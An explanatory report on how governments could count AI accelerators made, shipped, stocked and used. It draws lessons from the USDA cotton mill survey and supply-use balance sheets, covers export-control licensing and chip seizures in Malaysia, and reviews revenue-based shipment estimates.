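# Monitoring AI chip inventories and compute consumption through official statistics

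## What would be counted, and why governments lack the figures

AI accelerators, or AI chips, are processors built for the arithmetic of AI models. Leading examples are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units), Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend series. Every major AI product depends on such chips, and since 2022 the United States has restricted who may buy the most powerful ones. Governments publish monthly figures on the cotton that mills use and hold, but none publishes a comparable series for AI chips, showing how many are made, how many cross each border, how many are in warehouses and how many are in use.

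On 1 December 2026, for example, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament that officials "do not even know who is importing these chips", meaning Nvidia's, and had asked Washington for a list of the buyers. *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*, in The Straits Times, reports that officials wanted the names to enter the companies in a public registry and check whether equipment later left the country. Washington had just tightened its rules on shipments to Malaysia, and CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* reports that the minister asked how Malaysia was expected to enforce them without knowing the importers.

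Malaysia has a list of 117 approved data-centre projects, but the list doesn't give the number of chips. In July 2025 it placed controls on the export, transhipment and transit of high-performance AI chips of US origin, as Malay Mail's *Tengku Zafrul* (2025) reported. These controls generate a permit application when a chip leaves or passes through the country, but no record when one arrives to stay. Investigators looking for re-exported chips therefore have to search shipping manifests and customs declarations, as Johari explained in Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. Shippers can falsify those documents. In October 2026 customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport found 30 servers full of advanced AI chips described as "electronic components", according to The Straits Times' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia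 airport, customs authority says*. Johari has said that data centres will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use.

The American files are also incomplete because of how the export controls developed. The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it widened the rules to cover chips designed to fall just under the thresholds and overseas companies headquartered in China. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licence requirement, which the Trump administration declined to enforce. In April 2025 officials restricted sales of Nvidia's H20, a model made for the Chinese market. They partly eased that restriction later in the year, and in January 2026 began to consider sales of the stronger H200 to China case by case. In November 2026 a new rule added licence requirements for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia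 and Brazil.

Until that rule, companies in countries such as Singapore could buy advanced chips for their data centres without a licence, as Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* explains. The exception was Chinese-owned subsidiaries, which the 2023 licence requirement covered wherever they operated, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Sales to most other buyers in South-east Asia produced no licence applications from which Washington could compile the list that Malaysia wants.

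### From design to data centre

*How AI Chips Are Made*, by Grunewald and Phenicie, sets out the manufacturing steps. A designer such as Nvidia draws up the circuit, which takes a year or more, and sends the layout files to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC, in Taiwan, is the foundry for nearly all leading AI chips. It prints many copies of the circuit on silicon wafers 300 millimetres across. In the next step, packaging, machines cut the wafer into single chips, called dies, test them, and mount the good ones beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which is fast, expensive and supplied by three companies. Server makers then fit the finished accelerators to boards, and the boards into servers and racks. The racks go to a data centre, where they need power and cooling before they can run.

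Each step leaves a record, and each record has a different owner.

| Step | What exists afterwards | Records that arise | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Layout files | Orders to the foundry; later, unit sales and revenue | Chip designer |
| Wafer fabrication | Finished wafers | Wafer counts, yields, checks on customers | Foundry |
| Packaging | Accelerators | Package counts, test results | Foundry or packaging contractor |
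| Server assembly | Servers and racks | Parts received, parts in stock, servers shipped | Server maker |
| Export and import | Goods in transit | Licence applications, customs declarations, manifests | Exporter, carrier, licensing and customs offices |
| Data centre | Working machines | Delivery notes, equipment lists, electricity bills | Operator and power company |

Companies keep most of this information private. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes how the research group Epoch AI estimates sales, since designers do not disclose exact unit numbers for most chips. For Nvidia and AMD, the group works backwards from published revenue and likely prices. Revenue by country is a poor guide to where the chips went, because many of Nvidia's customers use Singapore as a central billing address but few deliveries arrive there. Singaporean and Nvidia officials gave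 that explanation in Gao and Hawkins's *Malaysia to tighten controls over Nvidia chip flow on US pressure*, after US lawmakers had read the mismatch as a possible sign of transhipment to China. The sales figures are consistent with either explanation, and delivery records would help show which is correct.

Governments have begun to create records at two points in the chain. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, added due-diligence procedures for foundries and packaging companies in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Licensing provides more detail. The Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires an exporter seeking case-by-case review of a sale to China to state how many units of that model it has shipped to customers in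 the United States. The exporter must also list remote users who are in China or seven other places, or whose parent companies have headquarters there. These files cover only transactions that need a licence, and the office collects them to decide applications, not to compile statistics.

A statistical form would also have to define what counts as one chip. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put shipments of the company's Blackwell generation at six million GPUs. An analysis by You and colleagues found that Huang was counting dies, and each Blackwell package contains two. The usual method counts packages, which gives three million. The same rack holds 72 or 144 GPUs, depending on the convention. The package is the more useful unit because server makers buy and install packages.

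### Flows, stocks and three meanings of consumption

A flow is a quantity per period, such as chips shipped in a month. A stock is a quantity held on a given date. Suppose a server maker starts October with 500 loose accelerators, receives 1,000 during the month and builds 900 into servers. The 1,000 received and the 900 used are flows, while the 500 at the start of the month and the 600 left at the end are stocks.

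Those 600 chips are inventory, meaning chips held for sale or assembly in ordinary business. A stockpile is chips an owner holds back for future need, for instance because it expects export rules to tighten. A warehouse count cannot distinguish the two unless somebody also asks the owner why the chips are there.

The installed base is the stock of accelerators that are in data centres and available for work. If the 900 accelerators reach a data centre in November but wait until 1 March for a grid connection, they join the installed base only in March. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) notes that chips do sit in warehouses when the grid cannot supply enough power.

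In this example, a table headed "AI chip consumption" could correctly show any of three things. If consumption means buying chips, the server maker consumed 1,000 in October. If it means building them into servers, as a mill consumes cotton to make yarn, the October figure is 900. If it means running them, consumption was zero until March, when it could reach 669,600 chip-hours (900 chips for 744 hours), or half that if the machines were idle half the time.

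Adding up purchases along the supply chain counts the same chip twice, once when the server maker buys it and again when the data centre buys the server. Sales also run ahead of use, and You and colleagues warn that their AMD figures cover chips sold, which customers may not yet have switched on. A chip can be used month after month, unlike a bale of cotton, which is used up in spinning. For leading chips from 2017 onwards, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. It is therefore hard to estimate a country's need for new chips from a monthly figure for use, or the amount of computing it did from its purchases.

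Diversion means moving a chip from its declared buyer, place or use to one that export rules do not allow. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, Malaysian customs stopped what it described as an attempted diversion in June 2026. Officers found 72 servers with advanced AI chips, declared as "computer components" and bound for another Asian country. Such a re-export requires a Malaysian permit. Because diversion leaves the world total unchanged, even an accurate global count of chips would miss it. It shows up only as a discrepancy between places or owners.

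### Adding up unlike chips

Epoch AI puts shipments by the five largest designers at roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. That total mixes very different machines. Analysts therefore convert chips into H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia H100 of 2022:

**H100e = the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's peak 8-bit operations per second**

An 8-bit operation is one calculation on numbers stored in eight binary digits. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion a second at its peak. This "dense" rate excludes the gain from skipping zeros, which manufacturers include when they advertise higher speeds. Google's older TPU v3 performs 123 trillion operations a second, so it counts as 123 ÷ 1,979, or 0.062 H100e.

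US export rules use a related measure, total processing performance (TPP):

**TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation**

If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result counts. For an H100, the TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The November 2026 rule lets a data centre provide up to 12 million TPP, summed over all the chips concerned, to a company headquartered in China or certain other countries before its chip purchases need a licence, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That threshold equals about 758 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports a rounder figure of 750.

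TPP and H100e agree for chips that, like the H100, work twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, because multiplying by the bit length cancels the gain in speed. They differ for older designs such as the TPU v3, which does its 123 trillion operations on 16-bit numbers and so has a TPP of 1,968. The TPU v3 counts as about an eighth of an H100 by TPP but a sixteenth by H100e. Converting a licensing total into H100e therefore requires knowing which chip models it includes.

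Both measures also leave out memory. The H200 has 141 gigabytes to the H100's 80 and is worth more to a buyer, but the two get the same score because they have the same peak speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule addresses this by capping memory bandwidth at 6,500 gigabytes a second as well as capping TPP at 21,000. The choice of unit can change a trend as well as a ranking. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a November 2026 finding that world capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. An official series would be most useful if it published unit counts by model, so that users could apply the weights that suit their question.

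### What the figures would be for

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that computing hardware is the easiest ingredient of AI for a government to monitor. Unlike data or algorithms, chips are physical objects. They come from a few suppliers, and big clusters of them use a lot of electricity. They add that computing power is easy to measure, report and verify. That is fair for a machine an inspector can examine, but Malaysia's difficulty was finding out who had the machines in the first place.

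Export control enforcement prompted Malaysia's request and needs the most detail, because an officer must know the buyer's name and the place of delivery. A grid operator needs less detail and could do much of its planning with a regional total and a delivery date. A chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, so a million new ones add about a gigawatt of demand before cooling. Supply planning already depends on counts that no official series provides. Under the January 2026 rule, shipments of a licensed model to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to customers in the United States. The applicant supplies the figure for US shipments, subject to checks by the licensing office.

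Governments also want to judge their own and their rivals' national capacity. An unofficial estimate from Epoch AI is that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. These shares are based on where the hardware is located, so computing power that Chinese companies have rented in Singapore counts as Singapore's.

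Agreements between states would require the most reliable figures. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international register of AI chips and caps on computing power, and compare controlling chips with controlling uranium. If two governments agreed to limit their installed chips, each would have to accept a count of the other's chips based on records it did not keep. A 20% error would be tolerable to a grid planner, but it could be larger than the violation the count was meant to detect.

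## How a monthly survey of cotton mills measures consumption and stocks

Every month the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) asks the country's cotton mills how much fibre they used, how much they have left and how many machines they ran. It publishes the totals in a report of a few pages called *Cotton System Consumption and Stocks*. Governments don't have any of these three figures for AI chips.

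The Census Bureau ran a programme of 47 industrial surveys, some more than 100 years old, until budget cuts ended it on 30 April 2012. USDA revived some of the agricultural ones in 2014. USDA's *Supporting Statement* for the revival summarises 24 public comments, many from people who had lost a source they relied on. Diana Klemme of Grain Service Corp wrote that the only remaining figures on soybean crushing came from a trade association, and that subscribers to an expensive Reuters feed got them first. Jerry Gidel of Rice Dairy complained that commercial firms knew the level of domestic demand while farmers and independent investors did not. The AI chip market is similar today, because outsiders have to estimate numbers that sellers know about their own business.

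### Finding the mills and getting answers

A survey of all mills needs a list of them, so in 2014 USDA planned to send a screening form to 500 businesses that might use cotton or manmade fibre. It expected to survey about 250 of them each month, whereas the Census Bureau had surveyed 131. Far fewer mills report now. USDA's February 2020 release, *Cotton System Consumption and Stocks* (2020), puts the number at approximately 50 a month, with about 95% of the country's spindles. The July 2026 release, *Cotton System Consumption and Stocks* (2026), repeats that sentence word for word, although the number of spindles more than halved in between. The sentence is probably out of date, so the current number of reporting mills is unclear.

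The list is ageing too. Van Horn notes in *Supporting Statement*, USDA's March 2026 application to continue the surveys, that the department has dropped the screening form. This probably does little harm in a shrinking industry, because a mill that closes is already on the list and staff will notice when it stops reporting. They could miss a new mill, but few open. Data centres open frequently, and a list from 2014, or even 2024, would miss much of the capacity that matters. A chip survey would have to keep updating its list, perhaps from requests for grid connections or from sellers' customer records.

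Federal law requires mills to answer, and USDA promises to keep each mill's figures confidential and use them only for statistics. Since 2021 nearly all reports have come in online, though the notes in the monthly release still describe mailed questionnaires. Staff send reminders by email and text message, then call the mills that have not replied. Some mills never reply, despite the legal requirement. Van Horn's application lowers the assumed response rate from 88% to 83% for the whole group of surveys, which also covers flour, oilseeds and fats.

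When a mill does not respond, USDA imputes its figure, or estimates it from the mill's past reports and current data. If the mill used 100 bales in June and the mills that responded cut their use by a tenth in July, 90 bales would be a reasonable estimate for July. This method works if cotton use tends to rise and fall together across mills. Chip deliveries are less regular. A company that installed 5,000 accelerators last month might install none this month, or 50,000, and other companies' figures would be little help in predicting which.

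The surveys are cheap to run, together costing the government about $1.3 million a year, nearly all of it for staff. The 635 businesses in the sample spend a total of 2,280 hours a year on the forms, or about 11 minutes per response.

### Checking, publishing and revising

Headquarters staff check that the reported figures are reasonable, add them up and use software to find totals that would reveal a single respondent's data. USDA then publishes the results to everyone at the same time. July's figures came out on 1 September. USDA revises the figures in the next month's release to account for late and amended reports, and publishes the final version in an annual summary.

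Some of these corrections are large. USDA first put mills' use of extra-long staple cotton, a premium long-fibred type, at 70,000 pounds for June 2026 (St. James, *Domestic Textile Data Shows Cotton Manufacturing Remains Weak*). A month later it raised that figure by 21%, to 85,000 pounds, and cut its figure for mill stocks from 139,000 pounds to 119,000. The total for manmade fibre stayed at 20.7 million pounds. American mills use so little extra-long staple cotton that one late report could account for the whole change. The first estimates in a chip survey could be revised as much, because a few very large companies would supply most of the total.

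### What the survey shows, and what it withholds

The table sets some lines of the July 2026 release beside the same lines a year earlier and in February 2020.

| Line in the survey | February 2020 | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra-long staple cotton consumed, bales | 1,691 | 260 | 412 |
| Extra-long staple stocks at mills, bales | 1,968 | 560 | 164 |
| Spindles in place | 1,230,000 | 581,000 | 545,000 |
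| Active spindles, pure cotton | 593,000 | 275,000 | (D) |
| Spindle hours, pure cotton, millions | 400 | 191 | (D) |
| Active spindles, blends | 539,000 | 219,000 | 193,000 |
| Spindle hours, blends, millions | 348 | 102 | 91 |

A spindle is the part of a spinning machine that twists fibre into yarn. Spindles in place include idle ones, active spindles are those that ran during the month, and spindle hours are the total time that all spindles ran. The July release also reports the amount of cotton in private storage, which excludes the mills' own stocks and the warehouse stocks that another USDA report covers. Private storage held 133,682 bales in July 2026, about twice as many as a year before.

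Users can estimate some figures that the release omits. Mills held 240 bales of extra-long staple at the end of June, used 412 in July and had 164 left, so they must have taken delivery of about 336. This is approximate because mills report consumption for the calendar month but stocks on its last Saturday. In July 2026 that was the 25th, so the consumption figure covers six days after the stock count. A chip survey would need to avoid such a gap, since a supplier might ship a large part of a quarter's output in the final week.

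USDA prints the mark (D) in place of any figure that would disclose one operation's data. If only two mills contribute to a total, each can subtract its own figure and learn the other's. The February 2020 release has no such marks, and neither does the one for February 2022 (USDA, *Cotton System Consumption and Stocks*, 2022), when there were still 1.04 million spindles. By 2025 the marks appeared on four lines of the annual tables: consumption and stocks of extra-long staple, stocks of rayon and acetate, and hours on pure cotton. In July 2026 USDA also withheld the number of active spindles on pure cotton, which had been in the opening highlights of the 2020 release. USDA doesn't explain individual marks, but as mills close, one or two firms dominate more of the totals.

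An annual total can partly reveal withheld monthly figures. USDA's *Cotton System Consumption and Stocks 2025 Summary* (2026) withholds the consumption of extra-long staple for March, April and May but gives a total of 2,391 bales for the year. The other nine months add up to 1,934, so mills used 457 bales in the three missing months together, though a reader cannot tell how much they used in each. Statistics on AI chip fabrication would raise the disclosure problem from the first release, because the total would be almost the same as TSMC's own figure.

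### Most of the cotton is in another record

About 97% of the American cotton crop is upland, the ordinary kind, rather than extra-long staple, but the survey does not publish mills' use of it. USDA gets a monthly figure from subsidy claims instead. Under the Economic Adjustment Assistance for Textile Mills programme, it pays mills five cents for each pound of upland cotton they use, and mills report in each claim how many bales they consumed and how many they still have in stock. In October 2025 mills claimed for 143,423 bales of upland, according to USDA's *Upland Monthly Cotton Consumption*, while the survey's figure for extra-long staple was 108 bales.

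The subsidy record needs no separate questionnaire, and mills have a reason to file on time, but its coverage depends on whether the subsidy is being paid. USDA has a similar programme for extra-long staple cotton, whose figures appear in the 2019–20 edition of *Upland Monthly Cotton Consumption*. From October to January, when the programme paid nothing, recorded consumption was between 778 and 1,275 bales a month. In February, the programme paid nearly $2 million and recorded consumption jumped to 70,456 bales, while the mill survey recorded 1,691. Mills cannot have increased their spinning forty-fold without the increase showing up in the survey. The most likely explanation is that the programme also pays exporters, who had little reason to file until there was something to claim.

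Licensing files for AI chips have the same weakness, because the January 2026 rule limits a maker's shipments to China based on its U.S. shipments. An applicant therefore gains by reporting a high U.S. figure, just as a mill gains by reporting more cotton. The licensing office can check the figure, but a statistician who reused it would want a second source.

The subsidy record also contains a simple mistake. Its "grand total" row adds the mills' end-of-month stocks of baled lint from October 2025 to May 2026 to get 480,771 bales. That total has no useful meaning, because it counts a bale that stayed in a warehouse from October to May eight times. Monthly consumption figures can be added because consumption is a flow, but the useful figure for a stock is the latest one, here 42,852 bales.

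### The supply-and-use balance

When the cotton industry asked for the survey back, Mark Lange of the National Cotton Council wrote that mill figures, together with existing reports on production and exports, would give "a complete picture of the cotton balance sheet". The balance sheet is an equation that has to hold for any material over any period:

**opening stock + production + imports = use + exports + closing stock + unaccounted**

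USDA publishes this balance every month in its World Agricultural Supply and Demand Estimates (WASDE). The figures below, from WASDE's *U.S. Cotton Supply and Use* (2026), cover the season from August 2024 to July 2025 and are in millions of standard 480-pound bales.

| Supply | | Where it went | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 3.15 | Use by US mills | 1.70 |
| Production | 14.41 | Exports | 11.90 |
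| Imports | 0.00 | Closing stock | 4.00 |
| | | Unaccounted | −0.03 |
| **Total** | **17.57** | **Total** | **17.57** |

(The supply column adds up to 17.56 because of rounding.) Subtracting mill use and exports from the supply leaves 3.97 million bales that should have been in stock at the end of July 2025. USDA's figure for the stock was 4.00 million. The unaccounted line is the difference, and the minus sign means that there was slightly more cotton at the end than the other figures allow for. Losses can't explain a surplus, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. A positive number would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that cotton had burned, rotted or gone missing, or only that someone had overestimated the crop.

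The unaccounted line is most useful when it changes. By 2019 the unaccounted quantity had been growing for several years, which showed that something was wrong but not where. Meyer, in *Cotton and Wool Outlook*, traced the problem to exports by comparing sources. The estimates of production, mill use and stocks had stayed consistent, but the gap between two records of exports, one from the Census Bureau and the other from USDA's own export sales reports, had widened. USDA raised its export figures for two seasons, and the unaccounted quantity shrank. According to Meyer and Dew (2026), in *Cotton and Wool Outlook*, USDA now also uses a third, internal source to settle the final export figure.

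A small residual is weaker evidence that the figures are right, because an overestimate of the crop can cancel out an overestimate of exports. The residual can reveal an error only if someone has counted the closing stock independently. WASDE's world table gives China's closing stock for 2024/25 as 34.84 million bales, with a loss of 0.00. Opening stock plus production and imports, minus use and exports, comes to exactly 34.84. Few warehouse counts would agree so closely, so somebody seems to have calculated the stock by subtraction. Most estimates of a country's AI chips today also lack an independent count. They come from adding up deliveries, so they have no residual to examine.

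The unaccounted-for 30,000 bales are less than 0.2% of the American supply, which is a very good result for a national balance. The same proportion of the roughly 20 million AI chips that the largest designers had shipped by late 2025 would be about 34,000 chips. If those were H100s, they would come to about 45 times the November 2026 rule's licence threshold for serving Chinese-headquartered companies. A chip balance as accurate as the cotton one could therefore miss a serious breach of export rules.

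### Whether an AI chip is more like a bale or a spindle

Data centres do not use up chips the way mills use up cotton, so the nearest match to mill consumption is the number of accelerators that server makers build into servers. At that step, a loose accelerator leaves the server maker's stock, much as a bale leaves a mill's stock when the mill uses it.

The cotton method applies almost unchanged at that stage of the supply chain. The server maker in the earlier example should have 600 loose accelerators at the end of October. If a count finds 590, 10 are unaccounted for, and the maker can look for breakages, a delivery logged in the wrong month or a theft. However, much of the world's server assembly takes place outside the United States, so an American survey would cover only part of it.

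Cotton is also more or less interchangeable. WASDE combines upland and extra-long staple in one total, and the standard bale needs only a small correction. The upland bales that mills used in October 2025 averaged 494 pounds, 3% more than the standard 480. AI chips, such as the TPU v3 and the H100, differ much more. A chip that sits in a box for a year also loses part of its useful life as newer models come out, while cotton stored in a dry warehouse for that long still makes much the same yarn. A stock figure for chips would need to show their models, and preferably their ages.

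An accelerator resembles a spindle in most of these respects. Both are durable machines that come in several types and can stand idle. The cotton form records how many spindles are in place, how many ran and for how long, and a form for data centres could record the same information about accelerators.

| Cotton survey | Nearest match for AI chips | Who could report it |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton consumed | Accelerators built into servers | Server makers |
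| Stocks at mills | Loose accelerators awaiting assembly | Server makers |
| Private storage | Accelerators and finished servers in warehouses | Distributors, buyers, warehouse operators |
| Spindles in place | Accelerators installed in data centres | Data-centre operators |
| Active spindles | Accelerators that ran during the month | Data-centre operators |
| Spindle hours | Chip-hours | Data-centre operators |

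The survey's question about hours makes it possible to measure how heavily mills use their active spindles. In July 2025, mills ran 275,000 spindles on pure cotton for a total of 191 million hours, or 695 hours each in a month of 744. They ran 219,000 spindles on blends for 102 million hours, or 466 each. The first group ran almost round the clock and the second less than two-thirds of the time, but a count of active spindles would treat them the same, just as a count of active accelerators would miss such differences in use.

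Spindle hours don't measure output directly, because the survey covers three types of spindle and an open-end machine makes yarn several times faster than a ring spindle. USDA breaks down the spindles in place by type but the hours by fibre, so readers can't tell from the release how many of the hours were run on the faster machines. An operator's chip-hours would have the same problem unless the survey collected them by chip model.

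The survey does not record how many machines mills remove or what happens to them. Between July 2024 and July 2025, the number of ring spindles in American mills fell from 520,000 to 379,000, according to USDA's *Cotton System Consumption and Stocks* (2025). Mill owners may have scrapped the missing 141,000, sold them for parts or shipped them to mills abroad. The difference matters little to cotton traders, but it would matter a great deal for AI chips, because an accelerator removed from one data centre can be used in another, in a country where export rules do not allow it. A chip survey would need an extra question about how many accelerators each operator removed and where they went.

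## Measuring how many accelerators are made

The American cotton balance begins with the size of the crop. The equivalent for AI chips would be the number of accelerators that foundries and packaging plants finish in a month. The main chip-making countries already survey their factories every month, but they count accelerators in the same categories as the chips in phones, cars and washing machines.

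### Where accelerators appear in official statistics

South Korea is home to two of the three companies that make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and its Ministry of Data and Statistics publishes a monthly index of semiconductor production. The index rose by 19.2% in September 2026, which the ministry attributed to memory chips, according to The Korea Times' *Sept. industrial output growth hits 15-yr high on chips* (2026). It fell by 7.4% in October, according to The Korea Times' *Industrial output, retail sales, facility investment fall in October triple whammy* (2026), but was still about 10% higher than in August. Lee Du-won, a ministry official, attributed the autumn's swings across industry to temporary causes such as strikes and the timing of summer holidays. He recommended annual comparisons as a better guide to the trend, according to Kim Hyun-dong (2026), in *10월 생산·소비·투자 '트리플 감소'*.

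An index shows changes in volume, so it can't be converted into a number of chips. This one also combines HBM, nearly all of which goes into accelerators, with the memory in phones and laptops. Epoch AI notes that SK Hynix, the largest HBM maker, has said HBM made up about 40% of its working-memory revenue in late 2024. A rise in the index could therefore come from AI or from a new phone. The figures for stocks are no more specific. Kim reports that manufacturers' inventories grew by 4.1% in October, but that figure covers all factory goods, and the ministry's separate index of semiconductor stocks also mixes HBM with other chips.

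China counts the integrated circuits its factories make and publishes the total. They made 497.6 billion in the first ten months of 2026, 23% more than a year earlier, according to Global Times' *China's electronics manufacturing revenue rises 21.4% as AI demand supports growth* (2026). Each chip counts as one unit, whether it controls a toy's battery or is a Huawei Ascend accelerator. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei and Cambricon, the two Chinese designers it follows, supplied about 910,000 accelerators in 2025, fewer than one for every 400,000 integrated circuits made in China that year. The ministry rounds its total to the nearest 100 million, so China could double its accelerator output without changing the published figure.

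China's industrial output series covers only companies with at least 20 million yuan (about $3 million) in annual revenue, as Xinhua's *China's high-tech manufacturing powers October industrial growth* (2026) explains. That threshold hardly matters here, because any factory that can make an accelerator has far more revenue than that.

Japan's economy ministry asks factories for production, shipments and stocks by product, in pieces and in yen. It separates logic chips from memory, but not accelerators from other logic chips, such as camera processors. Taiwan's economy ministry runs a similar survey, which could be more useful because most of TSMC's plants are in Taiwan. However, its categories describe the work a factory does, such as processing wafers for other companies, rather than what the finished chip is for. Taiwan also requires listed companies to publish their revenue every month,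 but TSMC reports a single total for all its customers.

Even an exact count of TSMC's most advanced wafers would be a poor measure of how many accelerators are made. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used about 10% of those wafers in 2025, and that Apple alone probably took more of the newest type than all four combined. If those four companies had cut their orders by a third, the total would have fallen by about 3%, and a month of strong demand for phone chips could have hidden the drop.

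The US Census Bureau asks manufacturers each month for the dollar value of their shipments, inventories and orders, in a voluntary survey called M3. Semiconductors fall within the category of computers and electronic products, and the Bureau excludes them from its figures for orders.

| Country | Unit | Category that would include an accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Index | Semiconductors |
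| China | Pieces | Integrated circuits |
| Japan | Pieces and yen | Logic chips |
| Taiwan | Quantity and Taiwan dollars | Foundry work and packaging |
| United States | US dollars | Computers and electronic products |

### Designers without factories

Statistical agencies send production surveys to factories, and Nvidia has no chip factory. Statisticians call this kind of company a factoryless goods producer, which means it designs, owns and sells a product but pays another company to make it. US statistics usually classify these companies under wholesale trade or services such as research, though some are classified under manufacturing. The Office of Management and Budget, which sets the official industry categories, decided in 2011 to classify them all as manufacturers but dropped the plan in 2014.

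Taiwan's survey covers the plants that make the chips, but it values their work at the price TSMC charges. Epoch AI estimates that the wafers and packaging in the four US designers' accelerators cost about $15.3 billion in 2025. Nvidia alone took in $111 billion from computing products between February and October 2025, the first nine months of its fiscal year. Most of the difference is memory, other parts and Nvidia's profit margin. Epoch AI puts the manufacturing cost of one H200 at $3,480 and the average 2025 price of the H100 and H200 at about $25,600. A survey in dollars would therefore give very different figures for the same output, depending on whose sales it recorded.

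The obvious remedy is to send the form to the designer. It would ask how many finished accelerators of each model the designer's contractors delivered that month, and how many the designer still held at the end of the month. Designers need these figures to run their business, and about half a dozen designers account for most of the world's output.

Nvidia's published accounts value its inventory in dollars, so the number of chips has to be estimated. In late January 2026 the company held $21.4 billion of inventory, including $8.8 billion of finished goods. Reuters had reported that about 700,000 H200s were in stock at the end of 2025, probably awaiting permission for sale in China. At cost, those would account for about $2.4 billion of the finished goods. If the other $6.4 billion were all B200s, which Epoch AI estimates cost about $6,400 each to make, Nvidia would have had another million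 chips. The real number was probably lower, because the newer B300 costs more to make and some of the stock will not have been AI chips. A survey form could replace these estimates by asking for the number of each model in stock.

### The Commerce Department's request in 2021

The US government has asked chip companies for similar data before. In September 2021, when a chip shortage was stopping production at car factories, the Commerce Department published a list of questions for chip makers and chip buyers. It asked makers about their inventories, backlogs and delivery times, and about the largest customers for their main products. Companies had about six weeks to reply, and more than 150 did, including nearly all the big chip makers.

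The department reported in January 2022 that buyers' median stock of the chips they had identified as important had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five days' in 2021. Days of supply means the stock divided by average daily use. The server maker in the earlier example had 600 loose accelerators at the end of October and had used 900 in 31 days, or 29 a day, so it had about 21 days' supply. At that rate of use, less than five days' supply would be fewer than 150 chips, and one late delivery could stop production.

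The request shows that a government can get informative inventory figures from this industry in weeks. But the median gave a small buyer the same weight as a large one, and respondents chose which chips to report on, so nobody could add up the answers to get a national stock. Replies were voluntary, although the commerce secretary had mentioned legal powers to compel them. TSMC replied but said it had not disclosed any customer's data, the data that would matter most for accelerators. The government made the request only once. Five days' supply was alarming because respondents had also reported a figure for 2019, but a monthly series would have shown the decline as it happened.

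### Dividing revenue by price

In the absence of an official count, most people who need a number for accelerator output rely on analysts. Epoch AI publishes its methods and much of its code, which makes its estimates easier to examine than those of banks and market-research firms. For Nvidia, it takes the revenue that the company reports each quarter and divides it among chip models:

**units of a model = computing revenue × hardware's share × the model's share ÷ average price**

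In the fiscal year from February 2024 to January 2025, Nvidia reported $102.3 billion of computing revenue. Epoch AI assumes that 95% to 99% of such revenue is hardware and the rest is software and cloud services. At 97%, hardware sales were $99.2 billion. The H100 and H200, which Epoch AI groups together, made up about 80% of those sales, or $79.4 billion. Dividing by an average price of $28,200 gives 2.8 million chips. Epoch AI's quarterly model, which uses more detailed shares, gave an estimate of 2.67 million for the 2024 calendar year in its January 2026 data.

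The price is the weakest part of the calculation. Nvidia does not publish one, and reports from 2024 ranged from $20,000 to $40,000 per H100. The same revenue would mean 4 million chips at the lowest price and 2 million at the highest. Epoch AI uses a narrower range for that year, $25,000 to $32,000, which gives 3.2 million to 2.5 million chips. Some of the confusion arises because Nvidia sells chips both on their own and in complete servers, and a server with eight H100s costs about 38% more than the eight chips alone.

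Google's TPUs take more steps to count because Google has mostly kept them for its own use. It buys them from Broadcom, which handles the later stages of design and orders production from TSMC. Epoch AI starts with Broadcom's AI revenue, subtracts sales of networking equipment and other customers' chips, and divides the rest by an estimated price per TPU. It estimates that price by adding up the cost of a TPU's parts and allowing for Broadcom's profit margin. If a chip costs $1,000 to make and the margin is 60%, Google pays $1,000 ÷ 0.4, or $2,500.

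The same method gives a rough current figure for July–September 2026. Broadcom reported $16.7 billion of AI chip revenue for its third fiscal quarter and forecast $21.7 billion for its fourth, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026). Its third quarter ended around the start of August, so July–September includes about one month of that quarter's revenue and two months of the next quarter's, for a total of $20.0 billion. Broadcom had said in the spring that networking would be about 40% of AI revenue, which leaves $12.0 billion for custom accelerators. If Google's share is 85%, as Epoch AI assumed for the spring, it spent $10.2 billion, enough for 850,000 chips at $12,000 each, the median estimate for the TPU v7.

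In November, Epoch AI published its own figure for the quarter, roughly 800,000. The two figures are close, but they are based on much of the same evidence, and the uncertainty in the price alone is larger than the difference between them. Epoch AI's price range for the v7 is $9,800 to $14,700, which would imply between 695,000 and 1.04 million chips.

### Working back from memory, packaging and wafers

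Another approach is to look at what goes into the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a second set of estimates, published in May 2026, for three inputs: advanced logic wafers, HBM, and CoWoS, which is TSMC's method of packaging a processor and its memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon. The four US designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

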